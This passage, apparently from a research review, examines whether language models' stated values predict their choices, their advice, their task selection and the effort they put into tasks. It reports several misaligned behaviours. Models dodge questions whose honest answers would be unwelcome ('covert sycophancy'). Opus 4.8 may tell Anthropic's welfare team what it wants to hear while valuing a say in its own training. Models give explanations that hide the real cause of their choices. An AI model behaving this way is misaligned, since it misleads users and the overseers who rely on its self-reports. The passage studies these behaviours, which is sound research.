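where R is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both times, and M is the number of mismatches. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1,421 mismatches, so a score of 0.18 implies that R was only about 155. A model with the same stated values that always chose the action expressing the value would match its statements in about 79 percent of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo managed 81 percent. Its high rate of agreement is therefore hardly evidence that its statements and choices have a common source. Shen and colleagues put the score expected from random answers at about 0.3, which most of the models beat and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not.

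### When the model may decline to choose

Some models avoid stating a preference. Gu and colleagues had to drop Claude 3.7 Sonnet from their comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84 percent of the general questions, even though they had asked for one of two options. In *Mind the Gap* (January 2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues found that whether researchers insist on a choice or accept a neutral answer can determine the result.

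The researchers tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which earlier researchers had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To measure what the models say they value, they asked which of two values should generally take priority, using five wordings and both orders of every pair, for a total of 1,200 questions. To measure what the models choose, they presented 3,000 hypothetical dilemmas, such as one in which the model is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. A language model had labelled each action with the values that support it. Each choice counted as a win for the values supporting the chosen action and a loss for those supporting the other. The researchers turned these results into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players.

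In some conditions the models could also answer that the two options were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. The last column shows the correlation between general capability and the agreement between the two rankings, across the 16 models that had a capability score.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
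| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B | −0.20 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B | 0.58 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

When the models could answer neutrally, they did so on between 48 and 100 percent of the abstract questions. Mahajan and colleagues left these answers out of the ranking. Suppose a model reliably puts truthfulness above creativity but has no general preference between privacy and creativity. A forced choice makes it pick one anyway, perhaps because of the wording, and this arbitrary answer counts as much as the firm one. If the model can answer neutrally, only the firm answer counts, and the ranking better predicts its choices in the dilemmas.

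Neutral answers in the dilemmas had the opposite effect because so many models used them. Versions of Mistral-3-8B were neutral in nearly all the dilemmas. A model that is neutral 98 percent of the time leaves 60 decisions from which to rank 16 values. The dilemmas it does decide are also unlikely to be typical, since it may choose mainly when one action is plainly worse for reasons that have little to do with the listed values. Two unrelated rankings of 16 items will often correlate at −0.2 or −0.3 by chance, so the negative correlations need no special explanation.

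The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 shows that forced answers can make a model look less consistent than it is. It doesn't establish that the model has unified values, because the improvement covers only the comparisons where the model stated a preference. Nor do the many neutral answers prove that it lacks them, since a single ordering of outcomes need not rank truthfulness above privacy in general. Someone with fully settled values might tell a small lie to protect a medical record but refuse to tell a large one to protect a shopping list, so that person should answer "it depends" when asked which value takes priority.

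A model whose dispositions vary with context would give the same answer, and so would a model that had learned to avoid controversial commitments, which is how Gu and colleagues explain Claude's neutrality. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could specify how harmful the lie is and how sensitive the record is. A model with settled values should become decisive once it has these details, and choose the same way when the same levels of harm and sensitivity appear in another context.

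Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by reminding each model of its own stated ranking. They put all 16 values in the system prompt, in order and with definitions, and told the model to always follow the higher-ranked value. If the gap arose because the models failed to consider their general values in a dilemma, the reminder should have helped. It modestly improved the correlation for a few small models, including Gemma-3-4B, but lowered it for many others, including all the Claude models. Andy Liu and colleagues had earlier found that similar prompts improved alignment by about 23 percent with three values and 4 percent with six, so the length of the list may be part of the difficulty.

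The scoring may also understate how closely a model follows the prompt. Suppose truthfulness is first on a model's list and creativity last, and the two often support the same action. A model that follows the list will choose that action for the sake of truthfulness, but the scoring will count a win for creativity too. Creativity then ends up high in the revealed ranking, although the model did exactly what the prompt said. The same problem affects the correlations without the reminder, since a choice between two bundles of values doesn't show which value in the chosen bundle mattered.

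### Recovering the costs behind a diagnosis

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) avoided much of this ambiguity by replacing value words with numbers. The researchers described patients to four models: GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, a model estimated the probability that the patient had a condition, which was structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children or colic in crying infants. In another, it said whether it could make a decision and which diagnosis it would give if it had to. The researchers counted "no" to the first question as deferring. The diagnoses were hypothetical.

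Knowing the probability matters because the same decision can come from different values. A model may diagnose heart disease because it thinks the disease is likely, or because it thinks that missing the disease would be terrible. With the probability in hand, the researchers could estimate the costs. They assumed that a decision a has the following loss, where θ is the patient's true condition:

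ℓ(a, θ) = c_FP if the model diagnoses the disease in a healthy patient (a false positive)

ℓ(a, θ) = c_FN if it declares a sick patient healthy (a false negative)

ℓ(a, θ) = c_defer if it defers, whatever the patient's condition

and 0 if it makes a correct diagnosis.

For a patient with probability p of being sick, the expected loss is (1 − p)·c_FP for diagnosing the disease, p·c_FN for ruling it out, and c_defer for deferring. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a false positive costs c_FP = 1, a false negative costs c_FN = 5, and deferring costs c_defer = 0.6. If p is 20 percent, the expected loss is 0.8 for diagnosing, 1.0 for ruling out, and 0.6 for deferring, so the model should defer. At these costs, it should rule out the disease when p is below 12 percent, diagnose it when p is above 40 percent, and defer in between.

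The researchers work in the other direction, observing the probabilities at which a model tends to switch between decisions and finding the costs that make those decisions most likely. To allow for noise, they assume the model chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−expected loss). In the example, the model would defer about 40 percent of the time, diagnose the disease 33 percent and rule it out 27 percent. If all three costs were ten times as large, it would defer about 87 percent of the time. The overall size of the costs therefore reflects how consistently the model chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, and only their ratios describe its priorities.

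The researchers also asked each model for its own costs, once for the condition in general and once for a particular patient. They then calculated how often each set of costs, combined with the model's probability estimate, gave the decision that the model had actually made. These are the averages over the four models:

| Condition | General costs the model states | Costs it states for the patient | Costs fitted to its decisions |
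|---|---|---|---|
| Structural heart disease | 58.9% | 63.8% | 73.0% |
| Colic | 48.9% | 49.4% | 65.2% |
| Fever | 41.5% | 43.6% | 66.2% |
| Diabetes | 29.0% | 21.8% | 86.8% |

Stated costs described the models' decisions less accurately than fitted costs did in all four conditions. Every model tended to overstate how much worse a false negative is than a false positive, relative to what its decisions implied. GPT-5 also overstated the cost of deferring. In the example above, a stated deferral cost of 2 would imply that the model should never defer, since diagnosing every patient would cost less. If the model then deferred on most patients, its stated costs would mispredict most of its decisions.

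The model seems to have fairly orderly priorities but little ability to report them. If the gap existed because general questions and clinical cases trigger different dispositions, asking about a particular patient should have narrowed it, since that puts the question in the same context as the decision. But the match with the model's decisions was almost identical for both sets of stated costs, averaging about 45 percent.

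However, the question about costs asked what the relative costs "should be", which is not quite a request for self-description, and the general version presented the task as helping to design a clinical decision support system. A doctor might say that deferring should be penalized heavily, because delays harm patients, and still defer when a patient's notes contain too little information. The decision prompt asked whether the model *could* make a decision, which the model may have treated as a question about whether it had enough information. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the difference between the two questions.

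The fitted costs have an advantage too, because Yamin and colleagues scored them on the same decisions they had used to fit them. A model that almost always makes the same choice is also easy to match, and some of the models deferred on nearly every patient. On diabetes, the fitted costs matched 98.6 percent of the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while its stated costs matched none. A rule of always deferring can score that well without revealing much about how a model weighs errors.

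Llama is a partial exception. In three of the four conditions, the costs it stated for individual patients matched its decisions better than the fitted costs did. For heart disease, the stated costs matched 68.0 percent of decisions and the fitted costs matched 49.5 percent. The fitted costs can do worse because the fitting procedure maximises the probability of the decisions, not the number predicted correctly. Averaged over all four conditions, the two sets of costs matched its decisions almost equally well.

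In a further experiment, the researchers changed the context of the decision by adding the model's own probability estimate, taken from the separate conversation, to the decision prompt. The patient was the same and the model had produced the number itself, so a decision-maker who weighs fixed costs against probabilities should decide much as before. Instead, the models deferred less, and the fitted costs changed substantially. The fitted costs also matched the decisions more closely. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, they matched every decision, up from 74.6 percent.

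The model was consistent within each kind of prompt, but its priorities shifted when the uncertainty appeared as a number. This shift counts against a single set of costs behind both kinds. A defender of unified values can reply that the number changed how the model interpreted the question, since having an estimate makes it easier to say that one can decide. The fitted costs of deferring would then partly measure whether the model treated its information as sufficient to decide.

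The researchers also told the models which costs to use. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but they often undershot or overshot the target and sometimes moved the wrong way. A model's decisions may therefore not follow priorities stated in the prompt, so a gap between stated and revealed preferences can reflect difficulty in applying values as well as ignorance of them.

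### Naming the deciding reason

Stating cost ratios may be too hard for a model. Freedman and Toni (2026) set a simpler task in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, published in June. A model chose between two options and named the attribute that had mattered most. In one version, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and the goal was the best outcome for a patient over five years. Other versions used public policies and software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, and all the choices were hypothetical. Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without reasoning.

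For each model and theme, they used choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight the model gave each attribute:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β_f·d_f

Here d_f is the number of levels by which option A is better than option B on attribute f, and β_f is that attribute's weight. If efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and A is one level better on it, efficacy contributes 1.5 towards A. If safety has a weight of 1.0 and B is two levels better on it, safety contributes 2.0 towards B. If the options are otherwise equal, the formula predicts B, and safety is the driver, meaning the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice.

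On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4 percent of choices, but the attribute the model named matched the driver only 61.0 percent of the time. Asking the model in a separate conversation to score the importance of each attribute gave nearly the same result, 61.3 percent. The models weren't naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3 percent of cases.

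The highest match rate the self-reports could practically reach is about 80 percent. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its driver supports the option that the model rejected, so a model that gives a reason for its own choice can't match it. Picking at random would also produce many matches, because often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option. If all three levels were equally common, a model that picked one of those attributes at random would match the driver about half the time. The self-reports' rate of 61 percent is modestly higher.

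Reasoning brought the named attribute closer to the driver in three of the four model families, in all three themes. It had the opposite effect in Ministral, but that comparison was between two separately trained versions. Close calls also explain part of the mismatch. The model's named attribute differed from the formula's 42 percent of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were most similar, compared with 11 percent in the quarter with the clearest driver.

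The formula could be wrong about what drove a choice, so Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the formula and the model pointed to different attributes, and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute identified by the formula changed the choice in 59.2 percent of cases, compared with 36.0 percent for the attribute named by the model. An outside observer using a simple formula was thus better than the model at identifying what its choice depended on, though the attribute the model named often mattered too.

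A plausible explanation can hide what really influenced a model's choice. In one of Gu and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-4.1, choosing a partner as Peter, picked a very attractive woman over one who earned more. When the researchers changed the name to Kate and reversed the sexes of the candidates, it picked the higher earner. Asked to justify Kate's choice, it cited stability and compatibility but not her sex, which was the only thing that had changed. A researcher who relied on that explanation would have concluded that the model had a preference for compatibility.

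A model's report of its own values is also an answer given in a particular context, so it needs checking too. One useful check would be to have a second model read the same problems and guess which attribute matters most to the first. If the second model's guesses match the first model's choices as well as the first model's own reports do, those reports contain nothing that a well-informed observer couldn't guess. If the self-reports match better, especially where the two models choose differently, the first model has some knowledge of its own priorities, and a conflict between its statements and its choices would then be more informative.

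## Choices that the model has to carry out

Nearly all the choices described so far were hypothetical. GPT-4.1's decision to swerve to save five pedestrians, for example, had no effect on anyone. A model that has learned what a decent person would say about such a case can answer well even if the same consideration never affects its work. To test whether a model's preferences affect more than its hypothetical answers, researchers have looked for choices that change what a user receives or what the model does next.

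Some of these choices have larger consequences than others. A user can ignore a model's advice about where to donate, but a user whose request the model refuses gets nothing. When a model picks one of two tasks and then has to do it, the choice determines what it writes afterwards. On a long task that requires tools, a preference could affect the model's effort in dozens of separate steps, even though the model is never asked for an opinion. Unified values should have some effect in all of these cases, unless a stronger value overrides them. A disposition that operates only when someone asks for a judgement would mainly affect the advice.

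### Advice and refusals

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested several of these levels in the same models. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, used five leading models from two companies, identified only as A to E. They first measured each model's preferences over 72 entities of a single undisclosed type. Each model compared every pair five times, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings. The models also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92.

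In separate conversations, a user said they had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two entities to donate it to. The ranking implied by this advice correlated with the preference ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user instead had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These correlations are very high partly because the two questions are so similar. The preference question asked which entity "has the most positive impact on the world", not which one the model liked, and most donors want to know the same thing. The prompt about the $100,000 also told the model to give more to the more useful entities. The result shows that a model's judgement of impact carries over from a questionnaire to advice for a user, which counts against a very narrow kind of context-bound disposition. But a model with consistent beliefs about which entities do the most good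 would pass this test even if it had no values of its own.

Refusals are more informative because the models are not asked to express a ranking by refusing. In the main experiments, Slama and colleagues made the models begin with a phrase of agreement so that they would answer. To measure refusals, they removed that phrase and counted how many attempts it took to get an answer to each donation question, up to 100. All five models needed more attempts when the entities ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Pairing two low-ranked entities caused more refusals than their separate effects would predict.

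This pattern may reflect caution about controversy. A model might rate controversial entities lower and also avoid recommending them because its developer trained it to stay neutral. The reasons the models gave for refusing partly support this explanation. Models C, D and E cited neutrality in 27 to 30 percent of refusals involving the lowest-ranked quarter of entities, but in only 1 or 2 percent of those involving the highest-ranked quarter, where they almost always said that donating was a personal decision. To separate the effect of controversy from the effect of preference, researchers would need to test entities that are equally controversial but that the models rate differently.

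### Picking a task and doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models from ten developers two tasks at a time. The model wrote A or B on the first line and then began the task it had picked. One experiment used Quora-style questions, and another used professional assignments from GDPval, a collection of realistic work tasks in 44 occupations. In the third, the model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task.

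To correct for position bias, Wang and colleagues added a term to the Bradley–Terry model. If A is the option listed first,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β_A − β_B + α]))

where β_A and β_B measure how attractive the two tasks are and α measures the pull of the first position. A positive α favours the first option and a negative α the second. The researchers estimate all the β values and α together, with a small penalty that stops a task's score from growing without limit if it always wins. They then rescale the scores to Elo points, on which a gap of 400 means odds of 10 to 1.

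In a constructed example, one task is 100 points more attractive than another, and being listed first adds 200 points. The model picks the better task 85 percent of the time when it comes first, but only 36 percent of the time when it comes second. Someone who saw only the second order would get the preference backwards. With the position term α removed, the formula gives 64 percent. This correction is large for some models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the first position added 964 points on the professional tasks, or odds of about 257 to 1. When the bias is that strong, the choices give little information about the tasks. The formula also assumes that the bias is the same for every pair.

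Among the questions, nearly every model most preferred a category that the researchers call leisure. To create it, they told the models to write about anything they wanted, then had a language model invent a question that each essay might answer. For example, an essay about fungi became a casual question about why scientists were making so many discoveries about them. The models preferred these questions to real ones from Quora, often by hundreds of points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while ethical judgements and product recommendations ranked low for all 20 models.

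The word "leisure" may be too strong. People wrote the real questions and a language model wrote the leisure questions, so the models could have been responding to the style of the text or to how easily it leads to a pleasant essay. A better control would use the same procedure to invent questions from ordinary assistant answers. What models do with free time also depends on the setting. When they could only write, an automatic annotator labelled 84 percent of their 400 essays "contemplative". When they had a terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A model with unified values could still do different things with different tools, but questions built from essays reflect only what it does when it writes.

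The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. An unwelcome answer lowered a question's score by 310 points on average, enough to reduce its chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar question from 50 percent to about 14. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids giving an unwelcome answer by choosing a different question. However, each model had labelled the questions itself, and a model might be more likely to label a question this way if it tends to avoid it. When all 20 models voted on the labels, the results were broadly similar overall, but differed most for obscene questions and those with unwelcome answers.

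In the experiment on length, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). For each kind, the researchers fitted a curve to how often a model chose the shorter version as the amount of output grew. They averaged the curve over the lengths typical of that model and subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. The difference was usually positive, meaning that the model chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and it tended to be larger in more capable models.

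A general dislike of long answers can't explain this difference, because it would affect creative tasks too. But the tedious tasks have right and wrong answers, and the models had to do them without showing their working. They may have chosen to sort 80 words instead of 160 to avoid mistakes, which isn't a concern when writing metaphors. Repeating the experiment with a task that is dull but almost impossible to fail, such as copying out a list, would show whether the models avoid tedium or mistakes.

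Different models' rankings of question categories correlated with one another at a median of about 0.79, compared with roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for their rankings of the nine industries in GDPval. Professional and technical work ranked highest, and real estate lowest. Agreement on individual tasks was weaker still, at 0.46, partly because each task was compared with only eight others, which made its score noisy.

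Agreement between models is weak evidence about whether any one of them has unified values. It would be more useful to know whether the same features of a task drive a model's choices in both collections. Product recommendations were unpopular among the questions, and real estate and retail were unpopular among the jobs. An aversion to selling things may explain both results, but the study didn't test this.

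More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions. The same trend appeared on the professional tasks, but it became weak and statistically insignificant when the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias. They prefer to include those models because they consider a choice that depends on position incoherent, whatever its cause. Mazeika and colleagues treated position bias as a sign of indifference, so they would presumably exclude it from any measure of coherence.

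### Is the task a real stake?

Economists often distrust hypothetical choices, so they give participants what they choose. Someone who says she prefers a mug to five dollars, for example, receives the mug. Wang and colleagues apply the same logic to models, using tasks instead of money. They argue that a model's choice has real consequences for it because it must do the task it picks.

A person who spends an hour sorting words loses time she could have spent on something else. A model loses no free time, doesn't remember the work afterwards, and in these experiments had nothing else to do. Having to do the task is a burden only if the model has some interest in what it does, and researchers must assume such an interest before they can treat the choice as sincere. Even less was at stake in practice with the professional tasks, because the researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens, although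 the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

Still, the design prevents a model from saying it prefers one task and then doing another. It also gives the model a reason to consider whether it can do the task well. Researchers could measure how much having to do the task affects the model's choices by presenting each pair in three ways, telling the model that it will do the chosen task, that another system will, or that nobody will. If its choices are the same each time, having to do the work made no difference, and the hypothetical version, which takes less work to run, would have been just as good. If it avoids sorting words only when it must do the sorting, having to do the work affects its choice.

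### Who is asking

Anthropic also measures which tasks its models prefer. For the *System Card* on Claude Opus 4.8, published with the model in May 2026, researchers ran a tournament among 3,600 tasks. They also rewrote each of 50 tasks to change only one property, such as difficulty. This gives better evidence of what causes a preference than comparing existing tasks, because difficult tasks may differ from easy ones in many other ways.

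Every Claude model strongly avoided harmful tasks, as Anthropic trains them to do. They preferred tasks of medium difficulty to very easy or very hard ones, but Opus 4.8's preference peaked at a lower difficulty than earlier models' and then fell the fastest. Opus 4.8's favourite tasks were mostly debugging and mathematics, whereas Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview had also favoured tasks about introspection. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Opus 4.8. Apart from the aversion to harm, these preferences change noticeably from one model to the next. Anthropic says it didn't test whether the models consistently act on their preferences across contexts.

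In a separate experiment, Opus 4.8 was given hypothetical choices between a change to its own circumstances, such as a say in its training, and an improvement in how helpful or harmless it was. It was more willing to choose the change to its circumstances when told that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. Changes concerning input into training and the deployment of its successors ranked first and second in the model's preferences when the prompt mentioned Anthropic, and ninth and twelfth when it didn't. The ability to end conversations ranked low either way.

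Opus 4.8's reasoning suggests that it doubted its input would have any effect unless Anthropic was asking. That is compatible with unified values, since a person would also care less about a promise from someone who can't keep it. The commentary *Opus 4.8 Part 2* points out another possibility, that the model tells Anthropic's welfare team what the team wants to hear. An experimenter could guarantee in both prompts that the model's input will change its training. If the ranking still depended on who asked, doubts about the promise would not explain the difference.

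### Effort for a preferred cause

Giving advice and choosing tasks both require a model to pick an option, but it can put effort into a task without considering which cause it prefers. To test whether preferences affect effort, Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. The user says they are in a competition and will donate the $1,000 prize to a particular entity if the answer is right. The table gives the correlation between a model's preference for that entity and its accuracy on 9,427 questions. It also gives correlations for refusals, where a positive number means the model refused more often when the entity ranked lower.

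| Model | Refusing donation advice | Accuracy on BoolQ | Refusing BoolQ questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.15 | Never refused |
| B | 0.76 | 0.55 | Never refused |
| C | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

Models B and C were more accurate when the prize would go to an entity they preferred, and this held on a separate set of 3,270 questions. But the effect was tiny. Model C's accuracy ranged from 88.9 percent for its least preferred entities to 89.5 percent for its most preferred. The rank correlation can be 0.64 despite such a small difference because it measures only the order of the entities, and thousands of questions per entity leave little noise to disturb that order. The researchers didn't change the models' preferences, so something else about the entities' names could have caused the difference in accuracy.

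Model D refused donation advice more often for entities it ranked low, but refused the reading questions more often when the prize would go to entities it ranked high. A single ranking of entities doesn't easily explain both patterns, and this is the study's clearest sign of context-bound dispositions. Model D's stated reasons for refusing the reading questions did not vary with the entity, so they don't help explain this reversal.

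The reading questions were a poor test of effort because the researchers kept reasoning to a minimum and required one-word answers, which left the model little room to try harder. The agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, left more room for effort. They came from GAIA, a test of research and general problem solving, and Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. Each model attempted each of 53 GAIA tasks and 16 Cybench tasks five times for each of its five most preferred and five least preferred entities. None of the five models did significantly better for its preferred entities.

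This null result can't rule out a small effect, because each model had only 1,325 GAIA runs per group. If about half of them succeeded and the runs were independent, the two groups would have to differ by nearly 4 percentage points for the difference to be significant. That is more than six times Model C's difference on BoolQ. When Slama and colleagues reduced the BoolQ data to the same ten entities, Model B's effect was no longer significant on that task either. They also suggest that training models to be helpful may make them do every task well, whatever they think of the entity.

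In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman used tasks where the quality of the work can vary more. Seven models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. The researchers had already fitted utilities to each model's choices, so they could offer the same model an outcome it ranked high or one it ranked low. Three language models then judged which of the two resulting texts was better, without seeing the outcomes.

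The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6 percent. A bigger difference in utility didn't raise that rate, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

The judges could detect better work. When a prompt pleaded for the model's best effort, the resulting work won 76.8 percent of comparisons with work from the same prompt without the plea. Work from prompts that called the model "world-class" won 61.2 percent of comparisons with work from prompts that called it "skilled". Work for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work for a competition with no sponsor, even after the researchers removed refusals. The models therefore did respond to what their success would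 fund, at least when it was something their developers had probably trained them to avoid.

Even so, a model can prefer one outcome to another without wanting the other to fail. Three of the four kinds of outcome involved saving the lives of people from different countries, people of different religions, or animals. A person who would rather save one group still has no reason to write a bad essay for the other. The comparison with no stated outcome avoids this problem, because saving lives should be a reason to do more than usual if there is room for improvement, and the response to pleas for effort suggests there was.

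But the models may have interpreted "do your best" in the plea as a request for a fuller, more polished text. The sponsor's promise contains no such request. Essays written after the plea were on average 17 words longer and used more rare words. A model could have made these changes because its strongest value is to give users what they ask for.

### When preferences govern advice but not effort

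In these experiments, models show clear preferences when they give advice or pick a task, but their performance on tasks reflects those preferences only faintly or not at all. Context-bound dispositions would produce this pattern, because a model would learn to judge causes and to answer reading questions as largely separate behaviors.

A model with a single ordering of values can also favor one cause when it gives advice or chooses tasks, yet work equally hard for either cause when assigned a task. This happens if it ranks doing the task well far above the difference between the two causes, so that its preference affects only choices the user leaves open.

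To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs a task in which the model can favour a cause without doing worse work. Suppose a user asks the model to improve two fundraising appeals, one for cause X and one for cause Y, and says that both matter equally. It has eleven rounds of revision to divide as it likes. If it tries to treat the appeals equally, it will give each five rounds and then give the eleventh to one of them.

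Let g(X) and g(Y) be how much that last round would improve each appeal, w the weight the model gives to quality, and v(X) and v(Y) the value it places on helping each cause a little more. A model with unified values should spend the last round on X if

w·g(X) + v(X) > w·g(Y) + v(Y)

When the round would improve both appeals equally, w cancels out, and the model picks the charity whose cause it prefers, however much weight it gives to quality. Suppose w is 10, v(X) is 1 and v(Y) is 0. The model picks X when the improvements are equal, but switches to Y once the round would improve Y's appeal by over 0.1 points more than X's. This switching point is an exchange rate between quality and the cause. If the model has unified values, the switching point should be about the same when the task is fixing the two charities' websites or translating their letters.

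The experimenter would first find out which cause the model prefers by asking it for donation advice in separate conversations. Swapping the causes between the two appeals would cancel any effect of the texts. The experiment would need about 200 runs for each kind of work to have a good chance of detecting a model that gives the preferred cause the last round 60 percent of the time. Detecting a half-point change in accuracy takes far more runs.

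If the last round went to the preferred cause in all three kinds of work, at a similar exchange rate, dispositions that only affect how the model gives opinions would not explain the result well. If each cause got the last round about half the time, even though the model reliably recommended one of them to donors, that would support the context-bound reading. But a model might also split the last round evenly because it thinks fairness to the two charities requires it. The experimenter could check this by replacing the charities with two technical features that the model also ranks but that don't raise questions of fairness, such as two fonts for the same website.

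## Changing the persona and looking at the model's internal representations

In most of these experiments the model answered as its default character, the Assistant, which a user can replace with a one-sentence instruction. If a model is told to play a villain and then picks whichever task will hurt the most people, this shows that it can follow the instruction and portray a villain. A model with unified values could do the same, just as an actor can play a murderer without wanting to kill anyone.

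Other observations would be more informative about the model's values. A preference might survive an instruction that should remove it, as when the villain refuses one particular cruelty. The role might show traces of the default persona, for instance if the villain grows kinder as the conversation goes on. Or the network might use the same internal mechanisms to choose as the villain and as the Assistant. Researchers can look for the first two in the model's answers alone, but studying the mechanisms requires its activations, so they use models with public weights.

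### Moral answers under two hundred personas

*Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 200 random personas for each of two questionnaires. Each persona was a list of facts, and one described a divorced 33-year-old Muslim man from Macao who lives in Italy and runs a farm. Answering as these personas, the models used six-point scales to rate moral statements, such as one about the wrongness of hurting a defenceless animal, and descriptions of people with various values. The ratings are stated preferences, and the models did not have to choose between outcomes.

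Each model's ranking of the values, averaged over the personas, correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 with its ranking when it had no persona, a stability that Lee and colleagues call "inertia". But an average over random personas can stay the same even if every persona changes the model's scores, for example when half of them raise a value by one point and the other half lower it by one. The researchers also found that three separate sets of 200 personas gave almost identical averages, but three large random samples of real people from the same population would too.

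Their other measure looks at how widely the answers spread. If p₁ to p₆ are the shares of answers that fall on each of the six points for a moral dimension d, then

I(d) = 1 − H / log₂6, where H = −Σ pᵢ·log₂pᵢ

H is the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when they are all the same and log₂6 when all six are equally common. I(d) is therefore 1 if every persona gives the same answer and 0 if the answers spread evenly. If half the answers are 5 and half are 6, H is 1 and I(d) is about 0.61. These are the averages over the seven models:

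| Moral dimension | Inertia | Share of answers on the two most common points |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 91% |
| Avoiding harm | 0.46 | 89% |
| Loyalty to one's group | 0.20 | 68% |
| Respect for authority | 0.19 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 62% |

The personas hardly affected answers about harm and fairness but had more effect on the other three. In three models the researchers examined more closely, the average score for tradition was 2.48 for personas without a religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christian personas. Changing the persona's sex made almost no difference to any value.

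Lee and colleagues suggest that developers' training fixes harm avoidance and fairness and leaves other values adjustable. That would give every persona a common moral core, as unified values predict. But the study didn't compare the personas with real people. People of nearly every age, income and religion think it wrong to hurt a defenceless animal, and they disagree more about authority and purity. Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi found in 2001 that people in most countries rank Schwartz's ten values in much the same order. A model that imitated all 200 people perfectly might therefore produce the same results. To test whether a value survives a change of persona, researchers need a persona who would reject that value, and a randomly chosen one, such as a farmer from Macao, probably wouldn't.

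A check on the order of the questionnaire items also weakens the case for a fixed ranking. With the original order, the five dimensions ranked harm, purity, loyalty, fairness, authority. With random orders, they ranked purity, harm, fairness, authority, loyalty. The rank correlation between the two is 0.6, lower than any that Lee and colleagues report between the default and the personas. The check used 60 personas, and a ranking of five close scores changes easily, but the order of the items still shouldn't affect a model's values.

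### Roles that take hold, and then fade

Persona prompts have a much larger effect when they describe the behaviour that researchers then measure. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play people with mild, moderate or severe symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The models then filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The average score was 1.2 for the mild persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the severe one. The persona accounted for 92 percent of the variance in scores, and the model for less than 1 percent.

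Differences in the prompts explain most of the contrast between this result and the inertia Lee and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues supplied facts about a person and let the model infer the values, whereas the ADHD prompts named the traits. The 92 percent figure also depends on how different the researchers made the personas, since three similar personas would have accounted for much less. The result shows how fully a model can take on a role but nothing about what it values, because a set of symptoms isn't a ranking of outcomes.

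The longer conversations are more useful because they may show some of the model's default behavior. Each model talked in its role for 18 turns with a partner who only listened and asked simple questions. Between turns 6 and 18, the models' self-reported symptom scores changed by 0.2 points or less, but symptom ratings by three other language models fell by 3.5 points for the severe persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. In the severe role, these ratings fell most for GPT-5.1 (5.5 points) and least for Claude (1.6). In a separate experiment, stories that the models wrote without a persona scored only 2.2 on the same scale, so the roles were fading toward the default.

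That may be because the model returns to its default, because an instruction at the top of a long text loses influence, or because a calm conversation offers fewer and fewer occasions to be distracted. Testing a trait on which the default scores in the middle would help separate these explanations. If a very talkative persona grew quieter and a very quiet one grew more talkative, both would be moving towards the default. If both grew quieter, the conversation would be the more likely cause. The mild ADHD persona can't be used for this test because its score was already close to zero.

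### Training one personality and asking for its opposite

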